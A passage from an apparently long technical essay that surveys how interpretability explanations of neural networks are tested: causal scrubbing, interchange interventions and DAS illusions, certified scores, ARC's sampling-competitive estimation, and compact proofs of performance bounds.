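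A hypothesis can also score highly when the claim being tested contributes little to the score. The hypothesis about where the two heads get their information centres on an earlier head that computes the share of opening brackets. When the researchers gave the two heads that earlier head's output on a random string, the hypothesis still recovered 84%, compared with 88% when the output came from a suitable string. The claim about the earlier head therefore accounted for only about four percentage points of the score.

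### The induction heads

The other test concerned induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when it sees "A" again. For example, if "Dursley" has already appeared, the model can complete "Durs" with "ley". In the standard account, an attention head in the first layer copies information about each token onto the token after it. An induction head in the second layer then uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "A".

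The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a two-layer, attention-only model, on text where induction is likely to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the two induction heads' activations with those from unrelated text. They used the higher loss as the baseline, so the scores measure how much of the 0.053 difference a hypothesis recovers.

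The naive hypothesis was that the induction heads get their queries and values only from the tokens themselves, and their keys only from the head that attends to the previous token. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together.

| Hypothesis about the first layer | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Every head contributes, but only through its average attention to the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
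| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four of the heads also keep their full normal behaviour | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token, and only for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The last change lowered the score, but the researchers preferred it because the earlier version left four heads untouched and so explained very little about what they do. The final version describes most of their behavior with a simple rule. The three heads often attend to every copy of the current token in the text. In the first layer all copies look alike, so this has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token alone.

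These percentages aren't comparable with the bracket results, because the baseline is much closer to the model's own loss. With a baseline of 1, the naive hypothesis would have recovered 96% instead of 35%. The induction hypotheses are also a weaker kind of claim, because they specify which paths carry information, and sometimes from which positions, but mostly not what the information means.

### What a high score can hide

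A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing by claiming very little. For example, a hypothesis might claim only that the bracket classifier's output represents whether the string is balanced, without explaining how the network computes this. A tester can then swap outputs only between strings with the same correct answer. These swaps can't change the average loss, so the hypothesis scores 100%. A score therefore means little without a measure of how specific the hypothesis is, which Chan and colleagues don't define.

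Redwood Research also notes that scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the dataset, and can barely separate features that usually do. The first hypothesis about the bracket classifier had this problem. It left out the check on the opening bracket but still scored 88%, and the score didn't indicate that the hypothesis could be corrected.

Errors in a hypothesis can also cancel out. Some networks have components that suppress a heuristic where it doesn't apply, like the negative name movers in GPT-2. On a dataset where the heuristic always applies, these components only increase the loss. Scrubbing them lowers it, which can offset the increase from scrubbing something else that the hypothesis misses.

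Breaking a correlation can have the same effect. Suppose two components each add an error of +1 or −1 to the output, always with the same sign. The total error is +2 or −2, so its square is always 4. If a hypothesis lets the tester draw the two errors from different inputs, they cancel half the time and the average square falls to 2. The scrubbed network does better than the real one because the hypothesis leaves out the correlation.

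Averaging the loss can also hide what a hypothesis leaves out. Suppose the toy network gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1 whenever the third letter is z, which happens in one string in a thousand, whatever the other letters are. The match hypothesis omits this fault, the network's worst. But scrubbing only moves the failures to other references, because one run in a thousand gets a z from the random string. The scrubbed loss therefore exactly equals the ordinary loss, and the hypothesis recovers 100%.

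Chan and colleagues considered comparing the whole distribution of losses instead of the average, but decided against it because an explanation would then have to account for noise. That comparison wouldn't catch the z either, because scrubbing leaves the distribution unchanged. A tester could catch it by scoring the z strings separately while still drawing replacements from the whole dataset, but would have to suspect z already. The z strings have an ordinary loss of 2.30 and a scrubbed loss of 0.11.

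Redwood Research responds to its own counterexamples by treating an interpretation as a defeasible argument, one that later arguments can overturn. It proposes letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the scrubbed behaviour most. That should expose the ignored inhibitory components and the broken correlation. It wouldn't expose z if the adversary looks only at average loss, because adding z to the hypothesis doesn't change the average.

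The test can also be too strict. It swaps activations only between inputs with exactly equal values, so it can't make the approximate swaps that suit a continuous quantity such as temperature. One early commenter on the post worried that the test's standard for calling something a circuit is too high.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, came to doubt the scores a few months later. Shlegeris wrote in the comments about results like these, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They might describe explanations good enough for AI safety work, or ones too incomplete to be useful. In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable available, but thought that faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models were infeasible. Shlegeris credited causal scrubbing with leading the team to stop trying, and now favours judging methods by practical tasks. Another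 participant replied that scrubbing had worked decently on many small models, and that the explanation of modular addition held up "quite well" under it.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing checks that permitted swaps do not change the network's behaviour. A related method makes swaps that should change the output and checks that it changes in the right way.

Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, which it may do by adding the first two and then the third. To test this, the tester runs the network on 1, 3 and 5, but overwrites the activation that supposedly holds the running total with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. This should change the running total from 1 + 3 = 4 to 4 + 5 = 9, and so change the output from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. An output of 14 is evidence that the activation plays that role.

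This is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions on which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops in full. In the basic version, each variable of the high-level model has its own set of activations in the network, and a function computes the variable's value from them. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if changing the activations and then computing the high-level values gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the high-level model. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how closely this condition holds.

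Geiger and colleagues fit causal scrubbing into the same framework, but its results can disagree with those of interchange interventions. Suppose someone adds to the match hypothesis the false claim that the third letter also affects the answer. Scrubbing can't detect the error, because the extra claim only rules out harmless swaps. The false model also predicts changes in the output that don't happen, which interchange interventions can detect. However, scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, often several layers deep, and so finds errors that single interventions might miss. Early work on causal abstraction made one interchange at a time, though later versions allow several.

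### The dormant-pathway objection

A variable may not have its own neurons, so many researchers instead look for a direction in activation space and copy only the part of the activation that lies along it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to train the direction so that copying this part changes the output as the causal model predicts.

In Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the authors argue that this search can create the variable it is supposed to find. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input x:

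- hidden activations: h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- output: y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The signal runs through h₃. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

If we now copy from a run with x = 7 into a run with x = 3, along the direction that points equally towards h₁ and h₂, the two runs have hidden activations (7, 0, 7) and (3, 0, 3). They differ along that direction only because of h₁, but the copy adds half of the difference in h₁ to each of the two neurons, which produces (5, 2, 3). The output is 2·2 + 3 = 7. The intervention passes perfectly on every pair of inputs, although it leaves the real signal in h₃ unchanged.

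Transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal GPT-2 uses in the indirect-object task to track whether the right name came first or second. They measured how much each copy reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the preference disappeared.

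Copying all the hidden activations of one MLP block, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, gave −8%, meaning the model's output shifted slightly towards the right name. Copying a single direction DAS had learned in the same activations gave 46.7%. After Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. Removing that part should make no difference if the direction carries a signal the model uses, so this is a quick and useful check.

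They also found a case where DAS succeeded. In the residual stream (the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to), DAS learned a direction with an effect of 140.7%, which the corresponding check reduced only to 127.5%. This direction lay between the heads that send the position signal and those that use it, and further experiments supported its role.

Whether a direction counts as "dormant" depends on the choice of axes, which is a difficulty for the objection. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer of the small network makes the illusory direction the faithful one and produces a new pair of directions, one disconnected and one dormant. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Wu and colleagues (2024), among others, dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation.

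In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a way to study the problem without settling that dispute. They prove that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of copying each part add up, to first order, to the effect of copying the whole. This is exact in the three-neuron network because that network is linear. Copying h₃ adds 4 to the output, copying the illusory direction adds another 4, and copying the remaining direction, along which h₁ and h₂ move oppositely, subtracts 4. These sum to 4, the effect of copying the whole layer.

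A part can thus have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. A larger effect doesn't show that the part isolates the concept more cleanly, yet the usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects. On a film-review task in one small language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying only the component along a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the whole input, the result came close to that effect across fourteen models.

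Copying the whole state involves no training, so it is a good reference for any learned direction. But a direction that scores higher than this reference isn't necessarily illusory. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, copying the whole residual stream gave 123.6%, and the direction they consider faithful scored higher.

### The nonlinear-mapping objection

DAS searches only for straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and the theorem by Sutter and colleagues mentioned earlier shows what happens without the restriction. It has five assumptions:

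- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for the task is then an abstraction of the network, under interventions that use values arising from actual inputs. The assumptions about information and outputs suggest why. A sufficiently complicated mapping could identify the exact input from the activations, compute the answer the algorithm requires, and set the activations to values that produce it, so the mapping itself would be carrying out the algorithm's computation.

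Sutter and colleagues admit that the theorem describes "a form of extreme overfitting" and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. They therefore trained reversible neural networks as mappings and tested them on held-out examples. In a small network that decides whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, linear mappings did much worse in the third layer than in the first. Powerful nonlinear mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer, so their scores no longer suggested that the variables were in a particular layer.

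The more worrying results came from networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights against an algorithm for the indirect-object task whose one internal variable records the order of the names. With nonlinear mappings, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. The 410-million-weight model begins to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Linear mappings approached a perfect score only once the model had finished training.

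These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They also show that every study with a learned mapping needs an untrained network as a control, as similarity scores do. The contrast for linear mappings is some evidence in their favour, but it doesn't show that networks store everything linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies of networks that don't.

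Causal scrubbing has a similar weakness, although it uses no learned mapping. Testers may rewrite the network's graph in any way that leaves its outputs unchanged, for instance by splitting one activation into a predicted part and a remainder. Such rewrites are often necessary, as they were for three of the first-layer heads in the induction study. In the extreme case, however, a tester could replace the whole network with a lookup table and explain that instead. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

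### Certified intervention scores

All these scores are averages over a limited number of interventions, and researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) proposes a way to address the resulting error. It requires the tester to declare in advance a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The goal is to estimate the average score over both distributions.

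The method then produces a range that narrows as results arrive. With, for example, 95% confidence, the true average lies inside the range throughout the run, so the tester can check it repeatedly and stop at any time. The tester can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results to match the declared distribution. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, the simplest version needs 738 tests to estimate the average to within 0.05. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary often needs far fewer.

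The certificate's scope depends heavily on the declared interventions. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. An intervention gave each remaining unit, with some probability, the activation it had on another image. At a probability of 0.1, the best simplification agreed with the network on 99% of tests, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. At a probability of 0.5, its agreement fell to 69%, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90%.

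Asiaee also certified circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. Copying the activations of just three name-mover heads from an intact prompt into an altered one restored an average of 96% of the model's preference for the right name, and Asiaee certified at least 90% with 110 tests. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it sounds, because the name movers act late in the network and their activations already contain whatever the earlier heads computed. The score also counts recovery above 100% as 100% and recovery below zero as zero, which hides the extreme values that Miller and colleagues found for individual prompts.

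Asiaee states that the method estimates a chosen score and can't show that the score captures the true mechanism. The method also doesn't protect against rare failures. A certificate of 99% agreement is compatible with disagreement on all the inputs that matter most, if those make up less than 1% of the declared distribution.

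## Predicting behaviour from the theory alone

Ablations and swaps change the network and then measure what happens. A tester can also leave the network alone, work out from the theory what it will do, and only then run it. The value of a correct prediction depends on the inputs. In rising order of difficulty, the tester can try to:

- reproduce the outputs on inputs that helped to shape the theory
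- predict the outputs on held-out inputs of the same kind
- predict them on shifted inputs, which differ systematically from the familiar ones, for example by being longer
- foretell an error that nobody has yet seen.

A table of the network's past answers is enough to predict its behaviour on familiar inputs. A statistical summary can also predict its behaviour on held-out inputs from the same distribution, because the patterns it captured still hold there. On shifted inputs, some of those patterns break, and the summary fails wherever it relied on a broken pattern that the network doesn't use. A theory that describes the network's actual steps should still predict correctly, because the weights haven't changed.

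A rough calculation shows how much more evidence the harder predictions provide. Suppose a true theory would match the network on 99.9% of familiar inputs and a fitted summary would match it on 99%. Each match then favours the theory by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Suppose also that the network fails on one input in a thousand, and the theory gives a 90% chance of failure on a particular input that looks unremarkable. If the network does fail there, the result favours the theory over a guess based on the failure rate by a factor of 900. About 750 matches in a row on familiar inputs would be needed to favour the theory over the summary by that much. If the summary matched the network on familiar inputs as often as the theory does, no number of matches would be enough. The factor of 900 shrinks if the input already looks hard, for example because it is long. If the network fails on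 half of all inputs of that length, the same successful prediction favours the theory by a factor of only 1.8.

Gao and colleagues made this harder kind of prediction when they said that very long lists would make their network close the wrong number of brackets. But even a perfect record of predictions wouldn't show that a theory describes the network's steps correctly, since the halves theory predicts every output of the toy network and is wrong about its internals.

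### Hand-built replacements

If a theory is detailed enough to specify weights, a tester can build the part of the network it describes and compare that with the learned part. The tester can also run a replacement test, which means putting the built part into the network in place of the learned one and measuring performance. Nanda and colleagues ran a replacement test when they swapped 433 neurons for formulas, but they had fitted those formulas to the neurons, so the formulas did not come from the theory alone.

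The clearest case without such fitting comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons are curve detectors, which respond to curved edges at a particular orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the learned weights how earlier layers assemble curves from lines and edges. They then used those ideas to write a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers of an artificial version, without copying the learned values.

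The hand-built neurons responded to synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations approximately as the learned ones did, so the theory had recovered how the neurons respond to shape. It did not recover their robustness, because the hand-built neurons did not handle colours and textures well.

That loss matters because synthetic curves vary only in the properties the theory describes, whereas photographs vary in everything else too, and the learned weights have to handle all of it. The comparison is good evidence that the theory captured a real algorithm, but weaker evidence that it captured everything those weights do.

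Measuring the classifier's accuracy with the hand-built part installed is a harder test, but the result, like an ablation score, must be compared with a baseline. If a network classified 70% of photographs correctly with its original curve detectors, 68% without them and 69% with hand-built replacements, the replacements would have recovered only half of the accuracy lost by removing the originals.

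### Simplified models that fail on new data

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for instance by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simplified network still behaves like the original when the inputs change.

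The models were two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The task was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening bracket. The models were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training, nearly perfect on unseen patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training. They seemed to compute the depth at each position in the first layer, then use the second layer to find the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth.

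Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's queries and keys, using directions computed from 1,000 training strings. With just four dimensions, the simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original on familiar patterns. On unseen patterns, where the original still did very well, the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight dimensions, it failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Grouping the queries and keys into clusters caused similar failures.

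Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified model matched the original on familiar and unseen patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. Anyone relying on it would have expected the network to handle deep nesting better than it does, which is the more dangerous error in a safety case.

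Friedman and colleagues also found a gap in a more realistic task. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions matched the originals' predictions less often in the new languages, and the gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. When they reduced a single attention head, apparently an induction head, from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on such words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original had predicted correctly. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to which bracket comes next.

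One likely cause is that the simplification keeps whatever varies most in the sample, which may not be what the network needs for harder inputs. In the bracket models, the simplified activations captured coarse features such as whether the depth was odd or even. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a starker example, a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. When only the top two directions were kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it performed at chance on the hard one until at least four were kept.

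Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that computing the directions from a wider range of inputs might narrow the gap, but the tester would have to know in advance which new inputs matter. They used small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the gap in a large language model is unknown. Their results still show that agreement on familiar data can't be treated as evidence of agreement elsewhere.

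### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a numerical standard for explanations. Someone who understands why a network behaves as it does should be able to estimate its average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as they could by running it on random inputs using the same amount of computation.

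Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, conjectures that some estimator can always match this error in about the time N runs take, if it is given a suitable explanation. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. The explanation may be about as long as the network and need not be human-readable.

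An explanation could pass trivially by containing the right average, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for a whole family of averages, with the one to be estimated chosen at random. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that untried inputs behave like tried ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred inputs, but the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate an average of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred inputs as 1s and stay close to 0 until there was a structural reason to change the estimate. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so deciding whether an estimator qualifies takes some judgement.

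Predicting behaviour from theory appeals for safety because it could estimate the probability of events too rare to find by sampling. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and finding a single case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understands this structure can multiply the three probabilities instead. But the result is only correct if the conditions really are independent. If one cause triggers all three together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

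In *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, ARC tested the idea on very small trained networks. Each network takes a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The smallest has ten weights and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, the relative sizes of a₀ and a₁ guarantee the right answer. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048.

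The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore tilted slightly away from the correct line, and the network fails only in the thin wedges between the two lines. The wedges cover about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the inputs, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this well by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. The analysis also shows that the errors occur when the two numbers are almost equal. Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to predicting a network's errors from its weights.

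The method did not scale far:

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Almost 100% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

In the 432-weight network, ARC identified what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. These neurons track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest so far with one position left out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not turn its partial account into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

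ARC also used the idea of leaving one position out to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. This network is more accurate than the trained one, which makes it a poor predictor of the trained network's mistakes. The trained network fails on 4.7% of inputs and the hand-built one on 1%, so the hand-built network must be right on more than three quarters of the inputs where the trained one fails.

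### Progress on random networks

ARC has since concentrated on networks with random weights, the state in which every network begins training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with the known distribution of the inputs and approximate how each layer transforms it. They track cumulants, which are statistics that include averages, covariances and finer measures of how a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants gives a better estimate of the network's expected output but takes longer to compute.

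For a fixed number of layers with n neurons each, they prove that their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they ran their main experiments with ReLU. At 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling.

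The results for rare events were even better. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Their method had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000.

ARC acknowledged in June 2026 that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and opened a public contest to improve them. In the survey *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant judged such methods uncompetitive on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Another entrant reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that an estimator based on analysing the weights did worse than plain sampling, and that a refined form of sampling scored 23 times better. For a later round with wider, shallower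 networks, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that combined the two approaches, with analysis counting for three quarters and sampling for one quarter. These are individual entrants' accounts, but they suggest that the winning method depends heavily on the network's shape.

The gap is larger for trained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but the current method discards them. ARC hopes to record such structure as training creates it and pass it to the estimator as advice. An ARC researcher wrote in June 2026 that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, ARC's executive director says that nobody can predict GPT-5.6's success rate on simple random mathematics problems by analysing how the model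 works. The same post gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

The standard is valuable even though no explanation of a large network meets it, because it sets a single numerical threshold that an incomplete explanation can fail to reach. The 432-weight network shows that an explanation can sound informative and still fall short.

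### Average accuracy and individual inputs

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) express a similar preference for predicting averages in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which argues that a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics is emerging. They want theories that start from the basic equations of training and make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. The predictions should concern aggregate quantities, such as a network's overall performance or statistics of its final weights, and a theory should state explicitly where it stops applying. They favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

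A theory is much easier to refute when it predicts a specific value instead of proving a bound. If a network errs on 2% of inputs, a proof that it errs on at most 90% is correct but compatible with almost any account of how the network works, whereas a prediction of 2.0% could easily have been wrong. Insisting on guarantees can also make a good theory look more limited than it is. Im and colleagues' theorem covered only five steps of training, but their formulas stayed accurate for thousands of steps when measured.

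A law about typical networks may not hold for a particular network. Simon and colleagues list the neural feature ansatz as a simple empirical law, although Tansley and colleagues built a network for which it is false. Simon and colleagues expect such exceptions in small or handcrafted cases and accept them to keep the theory simple. That is reasonable for a science of training, but a tester who applies the law to one network needs evidence that the network is typical. Likewise, the accuracy that Wu and colleagues prove is an average over random weights, so their method could do badly on an unusual network.

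An average also gives little information about individual inputs. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that a network's average loss is 0.01. Because loss can't be negative, at most 1% of inputs can have a loss of 1 or more. The average doesn't identify those inputs, and a one-in-a-million input could have a loss of up to 10,000 without contradicting the prediction. If an input with a loss of 10,000 became a thousand times more common, it alone would raise the average loss to about 10.

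Estimating the probability of a rare event directly, as ARC does, narrows this gap. Someone still has to specify the event and the distribution of inputs, and the result is a frequency, not a list of dangerous inputs. Showing that no input causes the failure requires a guaranteed bound. In the ten-weight network, one analysis gave both the frequency and the location of the errors, but only because there were just six regions to check. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so ARC doesn't expect that approach to work for much deeper networks.

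## Proving performance bounds from an explanation

The simplest way to prove a bound on a network's performance is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no theory, but the number of inputs soon becomes too large. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposed using an explanation of the network to write a shorter proof. This proof guarantees a minimum level of performance, and checking it takes less computation than running every input.

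The compact proofs method grades an explanation on how high the proven bound is and how much computation it takes to check the proof, not counting the time spent finding it. Both measures are needed because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation, and proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. Running the network on half of the inputs can prove an accuracy of up to 50% with half the computation, so a useful explanation has to improve on that tradeoff. Gross points out in an interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), that causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to the whole network as an explanation of itself. Under compact proofs, that explanation takes as much computation to check as running every input.

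### From an explanation to a bound

The tester first turns the explanation into an idealised network, which computes exactly what the theory describes. For each input, or group of similar inputs, the proof then has three steps:

1. Find a lower bound on the margin, which is the idealised network's logit for the right answer minus its highest logit for a wrong one.
2. Find an upper bound on the deviation, which is how much smaller the real network's margin could be.
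3. Count the input as proved if the margin exceeds the deviation. Otherwise count it as wrong, even if the network actually gets it right.

The share of inputs proved is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose a network has to return the largest of four numbers. According to the theory, it gives each number three times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to, so that the logit for an answer is 10 times the share of attention on that number. Given 7, 5, 4 and 4, it divides its attention in the ratio 27 : 3 : 1 : 1. The 7 gets 27/32 and the 5 gets 3/32, so the margin between their logits is 10 × 24/32 = 7.5.

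The real network's attention differs a little from the theory's. Suppose the tester can prove that the difference never changes the ratio between two numbers' attention by more than a factor of 3. In the worst case, every other number gains attention relative to the 7 by that factor, and the ratio becomes 27 : 9 : 3 : 3. The margin then falls from 7.5 to 10 × 18/42 = 4.3, so the deviation is at most 3.2. The input is proved because the margin is still positive.

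If the tester can only prove a limit of 27, the worst case gives the 5 three times as much attention as the 7, and the input counts as wrong. The network and the theory have not changed, but the tester has ruled out less. Some inputs fail even with the tighter limit. For example, given 7, 6, 4 and 4, a factor of 3 can give the 6 as much attention as the 7.

A proof in effect gives the part of the network that the theory omits the most harmful value that the tester hasn't ruled out, rather than zero or an average. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. If the network still gives the right answer with that value, it must also do so with the real one.

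The proof combines a program that calculates a bound from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. A false theory therefore leads to a low bound rather than an invalid one. (The argument assumes exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.) *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanisms, whatever method produced it.

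But a high bound from a short proof doesn't show that every part of the theory is true. The halves theory of the toy network is wrong about the hidden activations, yet a tester using it can quickly prove a perfect bound by multiplying the real network's two weight matrices. The bound follows from the multiplication alone, so the tester could delete the theory from the proof without changing the result. A tester therefore has to check which of a theory's claims the proof uses.

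### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP, and each started from a different random initialization. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

Their theory resembles the worked example. The last number in the sequence attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and its own value hardly affects this. The head then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the head.

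They wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof and 100 shorter ones. The cubic proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. To show that the network is right on 7, 5, 4, 2, the proof only has to check sequences such as 7, 5, 5, 2 and 7, 4, 4, 2, because a mixture of 5s and 4s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. It therefore checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, and its computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fifth power.

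This takes very little understanding of the network. Gross told Filan that it only requires knowing that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, with everything else treated as error.

The shorter proofs rely on more of the theory. They assume that every number well below the largest is as harmful as the most harmful of them, and they do not cover sequences where the second-largest number is too close to the largest. Some also replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and bound the resulting error. The table gives the average results for the main types of proof.

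| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Simplified attention | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Both simplified | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Simplified attention, cheapest error bound | 2²¹ | 0.316 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With the same amount of computation, brute force could check only a handful of sequences. The advantage grows with longer inputs. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

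The savings further down the table are less impressive. Simplifying the attention took slightly more operations than the ordinary sub-cubic proof and proved a weaker bound. It does make the number of operations needed to handle attention grow more slowly with vocabulary size, but this hardly matters in a network this small.

Gross and colleagues measured how much understanding each proof uses by counting the free parameters it leaves unexplained. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, the cubic proof 2¹⁴, and the shorter ones between 2¹² and 2¹³. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding tended to be shorter but to give weaker bounds on accuracy, because a shorter proof simplifies the network more. Within a single type of proof, however, the better the theory fitted a model's attention, the more accuracy they could prove. In one type, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of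 the variation in the bound between models.

These proofs also give more information about individual inputs than an average does. Each proof divides the inputs into cases and bounds each case separately, so a tester can see which cases are proved. If some inputs become more common, the tester can get a new bound just by reweighting the cases, although it may be poor if little effort went into bounding those inputs.

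### A small residual and a large loss

The attention part shows that a high similarity score can be of little use in a proof. Multiplying the relevant matrices gives a 64-by-64 table of attention scores from each possible last number to every number. Any such table is a sum of rank-one patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and the singular values measure the patterns' sizes. In the 151 models, the largest singular value averaged about 7,800 and the next about 13. The ratio between them averaged about 620.

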